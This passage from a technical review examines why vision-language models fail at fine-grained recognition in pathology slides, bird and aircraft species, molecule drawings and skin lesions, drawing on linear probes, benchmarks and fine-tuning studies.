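Opus 5.5 named two thirds of the cancers correctly, about twice GPT-5's rate with GIANT, although the slides and scoring differ. TITAN scored 87.7% without training on these questions.

The models had the most trouble with necrosis, but they could recognise it. Ge and Qiu also tested them on single patches, using AUROC to measure how well they detected necrosis. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patch with necrosis than to a random patch without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Opus 5.5 scored 0.97 and GPT-6 Sol scored 0.91.

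Ge and Qiu attribute the difference to coverage. If necrosis fills 5% of the tissue, six small random patches have a 26% chance of including any, so a model that answers "no" whenever it sees no necrosis will often be wrong. On one set of 13 breast cancer slides, GPT-6 Sol answered "no" for 11, although the correct answer was "yes" for 10.

However, letting the models choose their own views did not help. On 189 questions about breast cancer slides, GPT-6 Sol scored 58.2% with the six random patches and 58.7% when it chose its own views, about ten per question. Opus 5.5 fell from 65.6% to 60.8%, a drop that may be due to chance. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 67%. Either the models chose poor regions, or so few regions are not enough, however well chosen.

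Some of the errors on necrosis and the other report findings come from the answer key. Ge and Qiu took the answers from the patients' pathology reports and applied each report to every slide from that patient, so a slide may be labeled with necrosis that appears only on another slide. The trained classifier still agreed with the reports on necrosis 82.9% of the time, so the slides usually contain enough information for a better answer.

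Small metastases are even harder to catch with six patches. On 129 lymph node slides from the public CAMELYON16 collection, Opus 5.5 distinguished slides with metastases from those without at an AUROC of 0.68, and GPT-6 Sol did so at 0.58. TITAN scored 0.83, and a pathologist with unlimited time scored 0.97. Small metastases were harder even for Ge and Qiu's own specialist system, which examined every part of each slide. It scored 0.99 for large metastases but only 0.76 for small ones.

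### Newer models with code and time

The same kind of slide looks much easier in *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where models can write and run programs. In a version that covers models up to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, six models worked on ten CAMELYON16 slides with metastases and had up to an hour and a half for each slide. The software divides a slide into squares of 4,096 × 4,096 pixels, about a millimetre wide, and the model has to list every square that contains tumour. A square counts if at least 20% of it is tumour. The model passes if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is at least 0.90.

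In a second task, a model receives eight slides and must identify every one that contains tumour. It is not told how many do, and one mistake means failure.

| Model | Tumour marked (of 10 slides) | Tumour slides identified (of 10 sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 2 |

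On one slide, Sonnet 5.5 started with an overview, enlarged several regions and wrote a program that outlined the tumour by its colour and the density of its nuclei. It compared the outline with the tissue, corrected it and converted it into squares. Sonnet 5.5 found 162 of the 163 tumour squares and added 7 wrong ones, for an F1 score of 0.98. The program applied the model's judgement to the whole slide, so the model did not have to inspect every square. The program also calculated the coordinates, which seem to have caused trouble in EviPathBench's guided search.

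A model can fail a slide without missing any tumour. On the only slide Sonnet 5.5 failed, it found all 141 tumour squares but also listed 47 others, which lowered its precision to 75% and its F1 score to 0.86.

These results are consistent with the low scores for metastases in Ge and Qiu's test, which included slides with only small metastases. In the ten slides here, the tumour extends over about 20 to 160 squares. A square counts if at least 20% of it is tumour, so each slide contains at least about 4 square millimetres of tumour. Even so, Liu and colleagues note that strong models missed smaller deposits. Every slide also contains tumour, and the task requires the model to mark some. With one attempt per slide, a score of 9 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

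The reference outlines can also be incomplete. *JevNavAgent* (2026) points out that some CAMELYON16 slides contain metastases that no expert marked, so a model that correctly finds one loses points.

The second task is closer to a real decision because some sets contain no tumour. A model passes a set only if it judges all eight slides correctly, so its pass rate can be much lower than its accuracy per slide. If a model judged each slide correctly 94% of the time, with independent errors, it would pass about 61% of the sets (0.94⁸ ≈ 0.61). Sonnet 5.5's 6 out of 10 is therefore consistent with about 94% accuracy per slide, and GPT-6 Sol's 2 out of 10 with about 82%. These slides show frozen tissue, whereas laboratories use chemically preserved tissue for most diagnoses.

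Sonnet 5.5 failed on four sets. In one, it viewed a tumour slide at several magnifications and judged the tissue tumour-free, which looks like a misreading. In the other three, the software had removed earlier images from the model's working memory during the task, and the model acknowledged describing tissue without support from an image. Liu and colleagues do not establish whether this caused the wrong answers. If it did, those errors came from losing images the model had already found, rather than from its search or interpretation.

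## Is the detail lost, or seen but not named?

When a model gives a bird the name of a related species, the marking that distinguishes the two may have been lost before it reached the language model, or it may have arrived intact and the language model failed to connect it to the right name. The wrong answer looks the same either way. With open-weight models, researchers can investigate further by extracting the vision encoder's features and testing what they contain.

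### How a linear probe works

Researchers run labelled photographs through the vision encoder, which they leave unchanged, and reduce the features of each photograph to one list of numbers, f. The probe learns a list of weights w and a constant b for each category k, and computes

score(k) = w(k) · f + b(k)

The dot means that the probe multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results to get a score for each category. Its answer is the category with the highest score. If one feature tends to be high for aircraft with swept wings, training gives it a positive weight for the swept-winged types. Researchers then test the probe on photographs that were not used in training.

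The argument from probes runs as follows:

1. A probe on the encoder's features identifies new images accurately.
2. The probe only adds up weighted features, so it cannot have worked out the difference by itself. The features must have contained it in an easily readable form.
3. The language model receives these features, after the merger has converted them, and gets many of the same images wrong.
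4. On those images, the information was available and the model did not use it.

If the probe is right on a share A of the images and the model on a smaller share B, then the probe is right and the model is wrong on at least A − B of the images.

### Probes against answers

Yu and colleagues made this comparison in FG-BMK, the benchmark in which models confused species of one genus. One of its image sets contains satellite pictures of 27 types of aircraft. A probe on Qwen3-VL's features correctly identified the aircraft in 96.0% of the pictures, but the model answered only 71.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. If both tests used the same images, the probe got 4.0% of them wrong and the model got 28.7% wrong, so the probe correctly identified at least six out of seven of the images that the model got wrong.

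On skin photographs in 48 categories, the gap between probe and multiple-choice accuracy varied by model. Qwen3-VL scored 72.5% by probe and 66.5% by multiple choice, while LLaVA, an older model, scored 81.3% and 41.8%. Qwen3-VL's gap is smaller mostly because it answered more questions correctly, but about a quarter of the difference comes from its lower probe score.

The two tests are not equally hard. The probe chooses among all categories, while the model chooses from a set of options whose size Yu and colleagues do not state. The number of options can greatly change the gap between a model and its encoder. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024), LLaVA scored 46 points below its own encoder when given 100 options and 6 points below when given two.

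For satellite aircraft and skin, the longer list puts the probe at a disadvantage, so the true gap may be larger than it looks. On ordinary photographs of aircraft, by contrast, Qwen2.5-VL scored higher by multiple choice (94.8%) than by probe (62.1%). Yu and colleagues conclude that its features do not separate the aircraft well enough, but the difference could also have arisen because the multiple-choice questions were easier.

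FG-BMK's yes-or-no questions allow a fairer comparison. Suppose the probe's accuracy on the ordinary test is A, and its answer to "Does this picture show X?" counts as yes only if X is its top prediction. When X is the correct name, its accuracy would be A. When X is wrong, it would err only if its top prediction were X, so its accuracy would be between A and 100%. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, its overall accuracy would be between A and (A + 100%) / 2.

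| Images | Model | Linear probe | Probe converted to yes-or-no | Model, yes-or-no | Model, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, satellite | Qwen3-VL | 96.0% | 96–98% | 62.9% | 71.3% |
| Aircraft, satellite | LLaVA | 94.8% | 95–97% | 71.6% | 60.3% |
| Skin | Qwen3-VL | 72.5% | 72–86% | 67.7% | 66.5% |
| Skin | LLaVA | 81.3% | 81–91% | 59.6% | 41.8% |
| Birds | Qwen2.5-VL | 85.6% | 86–93% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
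| Aircraft, ordinary photographs | Qwen2.5-VL | 62.1% | 62–81% | 89.6% | 94.8% |

For satellite aircraft, skin and birds, the models score below the probe even in the same format. For ordinary aircraft, Qwen2.5-VL beats the probe, so the number of options is not the whole explanation. The model gets all its information about a photograph through its encoder, so the features must contain the detail its answers depend on, in a form that the language model can use but the probe cannot. The probe may also have had too few examples, since the ordinary aircraft set has about 67 images per category, compared with about 340 in the satellite set. Takishita, Gala and colleagues, in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, likewise found that a language model can make up for weak visual features.

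Yu and colleagues also blurred the photographs. The strongest blur lowered the probe's score on InternVL3's bird features from 69.4% to 40.0%. InternVL3's own multiple-choice score fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, and its yes-or-no score from 62.5% to 61.9%. This suggests that the model made little use of the details the blur removed, even though the probe could read them from its features. However, the yes-or-no score was already fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing, so it could not fall far.

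On ordinary aircraft, the same blur lowered the probe's score on Qwen2.5-VL's features by only 7 points, but the model's yes-or-no score fell from 89.6% to 61.7%. Here the model did rely on fine detail, perhaps including lettering on the aircraft.

### What a probe leaves open

A probe is trained on labels that may not have been in the model's training data. Someone who can't name any warblers might learn their names from a few hundred labelled photographs, which would prove that the person's eyesight was good enough, but not that they had known the names before. Similarly, a successful probe is evidence that the encoder kept the detail, but it doesn't show whether the model never learned the category or learned it from text and fails to connect it with the picture. Yu and colleagues attribute the gaps for skin and satellite images to the scarcity of such concepts in training data, which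 is partly a claim that the models never learned them.

The comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, in which Molmo scored 18 points below its encoder, avoids this problem because the encoder could choose among the same options without any new labels. Missing knowledge is also a less likely explanation here than it is for rare species, because the test uses everyday subjects.

A probe can also detect the wrong thing. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined chest X-rays with pneumothorax, air that has leaked into the space around a lung. Several models answered "no" when asked about it, although probes on their internal features could detect it. But many of these patients already had a drain, a tube visible on the X-ray. When the researchers left out the positive cases with a drain, the probe's AUROC for the medical model Lingshu fell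 from 0.786 to 0.598, so the probe had partly been detecting the drain.

On a second collection with cleaner labels, the probe scored 0.716 for Qwen and 0.746 for HuatuoGPT, where 0.5 is chance. The paper concludes that the failing models represent the finding, but more weakly than the models that answer correctly. The same error can therefore come partly from detail the model lost and partly from detail it kept but didn't use.

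A low probe score is harder to interpret. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers to measure the scores chance alone could produce. Even when a probe scores no better than chance, a more flexible probe might find information it missed.

### From the name back to the picture

Yu and colleagues also tested the link in the opposite direction, with three models that can both interpret and generate images. They gave each model a category name, such as "black-footed albatross", and had it generate a picture. They then used a probe to check whether the picture's features matched the category. A model that connects the name with the bird's appearance should produce a recognisable albatross.

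| Model | Birds: real / generated | Aircraft: real / generated | Flowers: real / generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniWorld-V1 | 86.0% / 64.9% | 62.8% / 27.0% | 99.3% / 81.1% |
| Bagel | 82.4% / 36.6% | 53.7% / 13.3% | 99.0% / 65.8% |
| BLIP3-o | 85.8% / 65.3% | 79.5% / 36.4% | 99.6% / 85.5% |

These figures come from the paper's table. The paper's text also reports falls for BLIP3-o, but with different figures (from 89.9% to 73.7% on birds and from 79.1% to 55.9% on aircraft).

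Yu and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign of weak semantic grounding, because the models' features separate real albatrosses from other birds but the models do not reliably generate the right picture from the word "albatross". Generating a picture is a stricter test than recognition, though, since many people who can recognise an albatross could not draw one that an expert would accept. Generated pictures also differ from photographs in ways that may confuse a probe, although the scores for flowers suggest that this alone does not make pictures unrecognisable.

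### How coarse captions blur fine distinctions

Some detail is lost between the encoder and the language model. One likely cause is that the merger first learns from vague captions, such as "a small brown bird drinking water from a puddle", which was used for LLaVA.

Training adjusts the merger so that the language model can predict captions that would fit either a wren or a sparrow. The prediction gets no worse if the merger gives both birds nearly the same features, so this stage of training does nothing to preserve the difference between them. The encoder may have kept that difference, but it becomes harder for the language model to detect.

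Yu and colleagues measured the effect by probing LLaVA's features before and after the merger. They then retrained the merger with captions that named the exact category.

| Images | Before the merger | After, ordinary captions | After, exact names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 79.8% | 73.2% | 75.1% |
| Dogs | 81.2% | 78.1% | 80.7% |
| Cars | 87.6% | 83.9% | 85.6% |
| Food | 94.3% | 93.4% | 94.3% |
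| Clothes | 69.9% | 67.3% | 67.8% |

Exact names recovered most of the loss for dogs but less than a third for birds. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some mismatch may have remained in their new captions, and the conversion may also distort the features.

The average loss of 3.4 points is small next to the gaps between probes and answers. Longer, more detailed captions recovered even less of that loss than exact names did. When Yu and colleagues trained both versions of LLaVA to name birds in free-form answers, the version with exact names scored 86.3% and the original 85.6%. So coarse captions contribute to the problem, but blurring in the merger cannot account for most of it.

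### Training data or the language model?

Zhang, Unell and colleagues had already traced where LLaVA-1.5 loses information, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 everyday categories. A probe on the encoder's features scored 85.2%, and a probe on the language model's last layer scored 77.1%. The model's own answers were right 22.8% of the time when it wrote freely. Choosing the category name that the model rated most probable raised this to at most 47.6%. Accuracy therefore fell by about 8 points between the encoder and the last layer, and by about 30 more between the last layer and the answer, even with the second method.

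They blamed the training data. LLaVA-1.5 correctly named 82.7% of the images in categories that appeared more than 10,000 times in its training data, but only 3.0% in categories that appeared fewer than ten times. The encoder's accuracy showed no such relationship with these counts, which suggests that the common categories weren't simply easier to recognise. When the researchers trained only the merger on ImageNet's names, LLaVA-1.5 reached 85.7%, as good as its encoder. On flowers, cars and a smaller set of everyday objects, training on captions that contained the category's name worked almost as well as training on direct questions about the category.

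A year later, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, attributed the fault to the language model. They used six tasks that depended on vision rather than names, such as judging which object is closer or finding the same point in two pictures. The models often did little better than chance, although their encoders' features were good enough for the tasks. According to Fu and colleagues, the answers also resembled those the models gave without seeing the images.

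*Hidden in plain sight* tested three explanations. Probes could recover the features at every layer, so the features had not degraded inside the model. Tuning the prompt helped only a little. When the team retrained the encoder, the merger and the language model separately, retraining the language model improved the answers most. This suggests that the language model is the main source of the errors but doesn't prove it, because the language model is by far the largest part and has the most room to adapt.

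The two explanations are compatible, since the language model may be the part that fails because its training never required it to use a certain kind of visual detail. The papers differ more on the remedy. Retraining the small merger was enough for ImageNet but was not the best choice for the tasks in *Hidden in plain sight*. This may be because naming requires a link between a pattern and a word, while matching points requires the language model to compare two places in the pictures.

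Several 2026 studies support the view that models leave visual information unused. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied questions about properties such as colour, material and shape. They estimate that 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's occurred even though the model had encoded the evidence it needed. Allowing for probe errors, they put the shares at at least 77.5% and 61.0%, respectively.

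Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, found that probes could recover the right answer from the middle layers of three models, but that this information had little influence on the output until the final layers. They tested this by swapping internal states between runs, which changed the answer only when the states came from late layers.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) describes an experiment that needs no trained probe. The method finds the image regions that a model's deeper layers attend to, then masks the image so that these regions stand out. Accuracy rose in the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families without further training. The method supplies no new labels, so the models must already have had some of the knowledge they needed. But masking also removes distractions, so it may have made the images easier.

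### The same content as text

Researchers can also bypass the encoder by describing the picture to the model in words. In pathology, models did well when they chose a diagnosis from written findings. Comparisons in chemistry are more direct, because the same question can come with either a figure or a description of it.

In *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research*, Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues (2025) compared image and text versions of some tasks from MaCBench, a benchmark of 1,153 questions. They tested four models that are now long out of date, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models did better with text on every task that had both versions. The largest difference was for X-ray diffraction patterns, which are graphs with peaks that identify a crystal. The models performed nearly 35% better when given the peak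 positions as numbers than when they had to read them from the graph.

In another task, the models had to calculate the volume of a crystal's repeating unit from its dimensions. The picture also contained the dimensions as printed numbers, and the models scored only 4 percentage points higher with text. They could evidently read numbers from a picture fairly well. With the graph, they also had to estimate each peak's position along an axis, whereas the text version gave them the positions.

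On the same benchmark, accuracy seemed to depend heavily on the kind of detail. The models matched hand-drawn molecules to the right SMILES string 80% of the time, but assigned stereochemistry correctly only 24% of the time, where guessing would give 22%. A model can match a drawing to one of several strings without reading every bond.

A successor, *ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, October 2026), tested much newer models. It paired every figure in a set of competition-level chemistry problems with a written description. The models solved each problem as a whole, and also one step at a time, given the correct result of the previous step. The table shows the share of points they earned.

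| Model | Whole problem: image | Whole problem: text | Single steps: image | Single steps: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 61.5% | 64.9% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.5% | 46.5% | 60.3% | 59.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.8% | 33.4% | 45.5% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 29.3% | 36.0% | 34.0% | 41.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 27.5% | 34.5% | 31.8% | 37.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | 27.3% | 26.2% | 27.9% | 29.1% |
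| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.2% | 29.8% | 30.4% | 36.5% |

Models no longer always do better with text descriptions than with images. On whole problems, four models gained 6.5 to 7.7 points from descriptions, and three did slightly better with images. Guo and colleagues explain that images help models with strong vision and hurt those with weak vision. Their own results fit this poorly, because Claude Opus 5 had the highest score with images and still gained the most from text, while MiniMax M3 was among the weakest and did slightly better with images. On single steps, Opus 5 did better with images, so its difficulty on whole problems may be keeping track of several figures during a long solution.

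Reading the figures is not the main obstacle for most of these models. When descriptions replaced the figures, Opus 5 recovered about a sixth of the points it had lost on whole problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol recovered about a twelfth.

The descriptions may be incomplete, however, in which case the comparison would understate how many points models lose by working from images. GLM-5.2, a model that accepts only text, earned 23.5% of the points with the descriptions and 52.0% when it could instead ask Qwen3-VL what the images showed. This gain suggests that the descriptions left out relevant details, though consulting another model may also have changed how GLM-5.2 worked through the problems.

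If a model does better when given a text description of an image, that also does not show why it misread the image. Whoever writes "the methyl group points towards the viewer" has both seen the wedge and interpreted it, so the description would help a model that could not make out the wedge as much as one that saw it but did not know what it meant.

### Species, molecules and tissue

For closely related birds, the evidence suggests that the model sees the detail but does not name it. A probe using Qwen2.5-VL's features identified 85.6% of photographs among 200 species, well above what the model's own answers would suggest. It is unclear whether the model lacks information about the species or fails to connect that information with the picture. The result applies only to good photographs. Even the specialist model BioCLIP lost accuracy on dark or blurred camera-trap images, so some of the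 detail was probably missing from the start.

FG-BMK contains no molecule drawings. The closest work using probes is *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), which looks for readable signals behind wrong answers about diagrams made of nodes and connecting lines. The best evidence for molecules is still the experiment by Guan and colleagues, who taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B to read clean drawings without changing its vision encoder. Their result suggests that errors on clean drawings arise mostly after the encoder, when the model interprets the features or writes SMILES. Writing SMILES was also the weakest skill in ChemInsight's text-only test. Detail may still be lost when molecules are drawn small in crowded figures.

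Tissue slides differ because much of the detail never reaches the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reliably recognised necrosis in single patches but did poorly on whole slides, where it saw only a few patches of each. This suggests it probably did poorly because it saw too little of each slide, rather than because it couldn't recognise the tissue.

For patches that a pathologist has already chosen, the cause is less certain. The nearest medical comparisons, FG-BMK's skin photographs and the chest X-rays, suggest that some features are weak and others are unused. TITAN's high scores show that slides contain enough information to name many cancers, but not that a generalist model's encoder preserves it. Outside researchers cannot use a probe to settle the question for GPT, Claude or Gemini, because the developers do not release the models' internal features.

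## What extra training and tools repair

Another way to find the cause of an error is to change one thing and see whether the error goes away. If enlarging the image fixes it, the model lacked usable detail. If labelled examples fix it, the model lacked the name for what the image showed or had not learned to use the visual information. This inference can be wrong, because most repairs change several things at once, and a new skill can make up for a weakness without removing it.

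### Swapping the parts of a model

Ghosh and colleagues tested 15 VLMs in their February 2026 comparison of VLMs with the models' vision encoders. CogVLM and LLaVA-NeXT-13B both scored about 48% on general questions about images, but on telling apart similar objects, flowers, pets and foods, CogVLM scored 77.3% and LLaVA-NeXT-13B scored 58.1%. General skill with images evidently does not guarantee skill at fine-grained recognition.

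To find out where it comes from, the researchers built their own versions of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, and changed one part at a time. Each middle row below adds one change to the row above it.

| Version | Fine-grained questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training on captions | 52.8% | 39.3% |
| Merger trained on captions | 57.9% | 41.2% |
| Stronger language model (Qwen2) | 63.0% | 48.3% |
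| Stronger vision encoder (DFN-CLIP) | 68.0% | 49.5% |
| Language model also trained on captions | 73.4% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, for comparison | 87.9% | 62.4% |

Each change added about 5 points on the fine-grained questions, but only the stronger language model added much on the general ones. The gains on the fine-grained questions are similar partly because of the order in which the changes were made, so they are not fixed measures of how much each component contributes to the errors. Without caption training, switching to Qwen2 added 8.6 points instead of 5.1, and once Qwen2 was in place, training the merger on captions added only 1.6.

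The stronger encoder improved the VLM's accuracy but did not bring it closer to the encoder's own. The older encoder scored 86.7% on its own, almost 24 points more than the VLM built on it with Qwen2. The stronger encoder scored about 92.5% on its own, and the VLM built on it was still about 24 points behind. Training the language model on captions as well cut the gap to 19 points, which suggests that part of the gap came from too little training of the language model on the encoder's features.

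Qwen2-VL-7B uses the same encoder and language model and scores less than 5 points below the encoder. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of its lead to the amount of training, 1.4 trillion tokens compared with at most 400 million in their own experiments. They could not test this, and Qwen2-VL's design also differs. Caption quality mattered little. Detailed captions written by people gave 72.3%, and web captions 73.4%. However, a caption can describe a flower at length without naming its species, and both collections contained fewer than a million images.

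In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models' problem is a lack of names. They showed a shape in one picture and asked which of four shapes in a second picture matched it. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 99.7% of the time for familiar shapes such as stars and circles, but only 57.1% of the time for random squiggles. The right squiggle could be identified from the model's internal features 86.1% of the time. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered its score on squiggles to 37.7%, apparently because it described them in words that did not fit.

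Teaching models made-up names for the squiggles closed much of the gap. Training them directly on the matching task worked even better. It taught them to compare shapes without names, and they relied less on words. That skill may matter more than naming for a zebra's stripes, which have no names.

### How BioCLIP-2 learns from taxonomy

Training on labelled photographs can help a model identify species. BioCLIP-2 named about twice as many species correctly as the best VLM in Bio-VQA. In *BioCLIP 2*, Gu, Stevens and colleagues (2025) took a CLIP encoder trained on web images and trained it further on 214 million images of organisms from 952,257 groups, most of them species.

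The label for a mule deer lists all seven ranks: Animalia Chordata Mammalia Artiodactyla Cervidae *Odocoileus hemionus*. The training is contrastive, like CLIP's, with these labels in place of web captions. For photograph i, the quantity to reduce is

loss = −log [exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, j)/τ)]

where s(i, j) is the similarity between photograph i and label j, the sum runs over all labels in the batch, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the closest competitors count. The label for a white-tailed deer differs from the mule deer's only in the last word, so the text encoder gives the two labels similar features. Photographs of both deer therefore end up near each other, but the last word still pushes them apart.

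*BioCLIP* (2023) introduced this use of taxonomic labels. The hierarchy may contribute less than the names. In a smaller experiment with 10 million images, training on scientific names alone lowered the score on a test about fish habitats by only 1.3%. Replacing the text with unrelated category numbers gave worse results on every test. Gu and colleagues also mixed 26 million ordinary captioned images into the main training so that the encoder would keep its general knowledge. They found that this improved its recognition of species too.

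Comparing the encoder before and after this training is a good test of what it lacked. In the first pair of columns below, the encoder received only the category names. In the second pair, it also received five labelled pictures of each category.

| Images | Names only: before | Names only: after | Five examples: before | Five examples: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North American birds | 66.5% | 74.9% | 68.2% | 92.4% |
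| Rare species | 35.2% | 76.8% | 53.3% | 77.2% |
| Plankton | 1.3% | 3.9% | 48.2% | 50.5% |

The columns with examples mainly show how well the features separate the categories, because the results no longer depend on the encoder having learned the names. The features improved a great deal for birds and rare species. Training taught the encoder to preserve differences it had previously failed to preserve, as well as the matching names. An encoder without the right training can therefore fail to represent detail clearly even when the photograph contains enough of it.

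Plankton is the exception. After training on 214 million labelled images, the encoder's features for plankton were about as good as before, and it still could not match them to the names, though five labelled examples helped considerably.

### Teaching a document reader to read molecules

Tang, Dang and Wang tried to train DeepSeek-OCR-2, a VLM that reads documents, to read molecule drawings (*Fine-tuning DeepSeek-OCR-2 for Molecular Structure Recognition*, April 2026). Before training, the model wrote the exact SMILES for almost none of the drawings in any test set.

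Training all of the model's weights at once failed. Tang and colleagues mention unstable training but do not analyse the cause. Large corrections for an unfamiliar notation may have damaged visual layers that already worked. They therefore began with a gentler method called LoRA, which leaves each original table of weights W alone and trains a small addition to it:

new weights = W + B × A

B and A are narrow tables. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while a B with 16 columns and an A with 16 rows hold 32,000 in total. This limits the ways training can adjust the model. Tang and colleagues applied LoRA to the part that writes text and to the connection between vision and language.

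In the second stage, they trained most of the model's weights on 800,000 drawings. They kept the lowest visual layers fixed and let the rest of the visual branch change more slowly than the language branch. The table shows the share of exact matches.

| Drawings | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | DECIMER | MolScribe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-made (Indigo) | 68.4% | 74.3% | 69.6% | 97.5% |
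| Computer-made (ChemDraw) | 65.1% | 72.2% | 86.1% | 93.8% |
| US patents | 50.6% | 61.0% | 41.1% | 92.6% |
| Journal articles | 24.8% | 29.9% | 46.5% | 71.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the first stage, which used either 96,000 or 192,000 examples (the paper gives both numbers). The original score of zero is therefore weak evidence about the model's vision, because the model had mostly lacked practice in turning drawings into SMILES.

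The result is 17 points behind DECIMER on journal articles, although Tang and colleagues call the two broadly comparable. Its lead on US patents is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the DECIMER scores come from older publications and a later version of DECIMER reached 58.4% in another comparison. Tang and colleagues also conclude that predicting atoms and bonds explicitly, as MolScribe does, currently works better than writing SMILES as text. That may not hold in general, because the Qwen2.5-VL-7B that Guan and colleagues trained also writes SMILES directly and read clean drawings well.

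### Rewarding the right molecule

Ordinary training teaches a model to copy one SMILES string for each molecule. A molecule has many correct strings, so training penalizes the model even when it writes a different correct one. This is a particular problem for the handedness marks @ and @@, which depend on how the string is written.

*MolSight*, the compact specialist system and not the chemistry VLM of the same name, adds a stage of reinforcement learning to deal with this. For each drawing, the procedure is as follows:

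1. The model writes several SMILES strings.
2. Chemistry software turns each string into a molecule and compares it with the correct one. The reward is 0.4 × Tanimoto similarity + 0.6 × structure score.
3. Training makes strings with above-average rewards for that drawing more likely, and the others less likely.

The structure score is 1 for the correct molecule, 0.3 for a wrong molecule with the right number of atoms, and 0.1 for any other valid molecule. An invalid string receives no reward. If the similarity measure ignores handedness, the mirror image of the correct molecule receives 0.4 × 1 for similarity plus 0.6 × 0.3 for structure, or 0.58, while any correct string receives 1. The model learns nothing from a drawing if all its strings receive the same reward, so it must already get the molecule right some of the time.

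This stage raised accuracy for stereochemical molecules from 80.1% to 87.1% on computer-made drawings and from 71.0% to 80.6% on CLEF, a set of patent drawings. The stage also used 200,000 new drawings of easily confused molecules, but most of the improvement depended on rewarding the exact structure. With the same new drawings and a reward based only on similarity, accuracy was 81.8% on the computer-made drawings and 74.3% on CLEF.

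The patent result is less certain than the other. CLEF has only about 320 drawings with handedness, so the gain is about 30 drawings. Longer ordinary training may also have achieved part of that gain, since a version trained for 30 rounds without this stage apparently reached 76.0%.

Tang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on their model, but it did not help. The connections between atoms became slightly more accurate, but exact matches became rarer. They explain that the model shifted towards equivalent or nearly correct structures and away from the exact string the benchmark required. If they scored answers by comparing text, they may have counted some correct molecules as errors. MolSight was also more accurate before reinforcement learning, with the connections right in about 95% of the computer-made drawings, so its attempts more often included a correct answer to reward.

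### An old network and two new models

The models in these experiments are small or old, but *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026) compares domain training with two of the strongest generalist models of October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Lynch, a dermatologist, used 200 skin lesions that a laboratory had diagnosed from biopsies. The models received two photographs of each lesion, one ordinary close-up and one taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens with its own light. They did not receive the tissue slides, so the test does not directly measure performance on pathology.

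The specialist was Inception v3, an image network that Google published in 2015. Lynch took a version already trained on everyday photographs and trained it further on 68,011 skin images for about twenty minutes. All three models chose from the same six diagnoses, although the generalists could also answer "unsure".

| Diagnosis | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
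| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis (can become cancer) | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Mole | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis (harmless) | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All | 200 | 84 (42%) | 85 (42%) | 125 (62%) |

A gap of 20 points on 200 lesions is too large to attribute to chance, but chance may explain the differences for individual diagnoses, such as melanoma. The test has one author and used one prompt. The specialist also had the advantage of training on similar images. Lynch removed every photograph of the test patients from its training data, but the training and test images come from the same public archive and may have been taken with the same cameras and in similar ways.

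Both generalists overused one diagnosis. GPT-6 Astra called 75 lesions basal cell carcinoma when only 25 were, so its perfect score on that diagnosis reflects how readily it gave that answer. Claude Fable 5.1 called 53 lesions actinic keratosis when only 20 were. When Lynch also counted each model's second choice, the generalists' scores rose to 134 and 138. Random second choices would have corrected about 23 of each model's errors, but the models' own second choices corrected 50 and 53, so they had often detected something relevant but ranked the diagnoses badly. Some of the improvement from training may therefore come from better ranking rather than a better ability to see the lesion.

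The old network's higher accuracy does not make it safer. It classified 14 of the 17 melanomas it missed as harmless. GPT-6 Astra misclassified 14 of the 30 melanomas as basal cell carcinoma, an error that would still lead to treatment.

A larger study of dermatologists offers a comparison for these scores, though it used different images. In *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, McNulty (2026) reports that doctors with more than ten years of experience named 74.2% of lesions correctly. PanDerm, a modern specialist model, reached 72.2%, and an early image network reached 56.7%. Domain training can therefore produce much better results than a short round of training on an old network.

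### When training teaches the wrong cue

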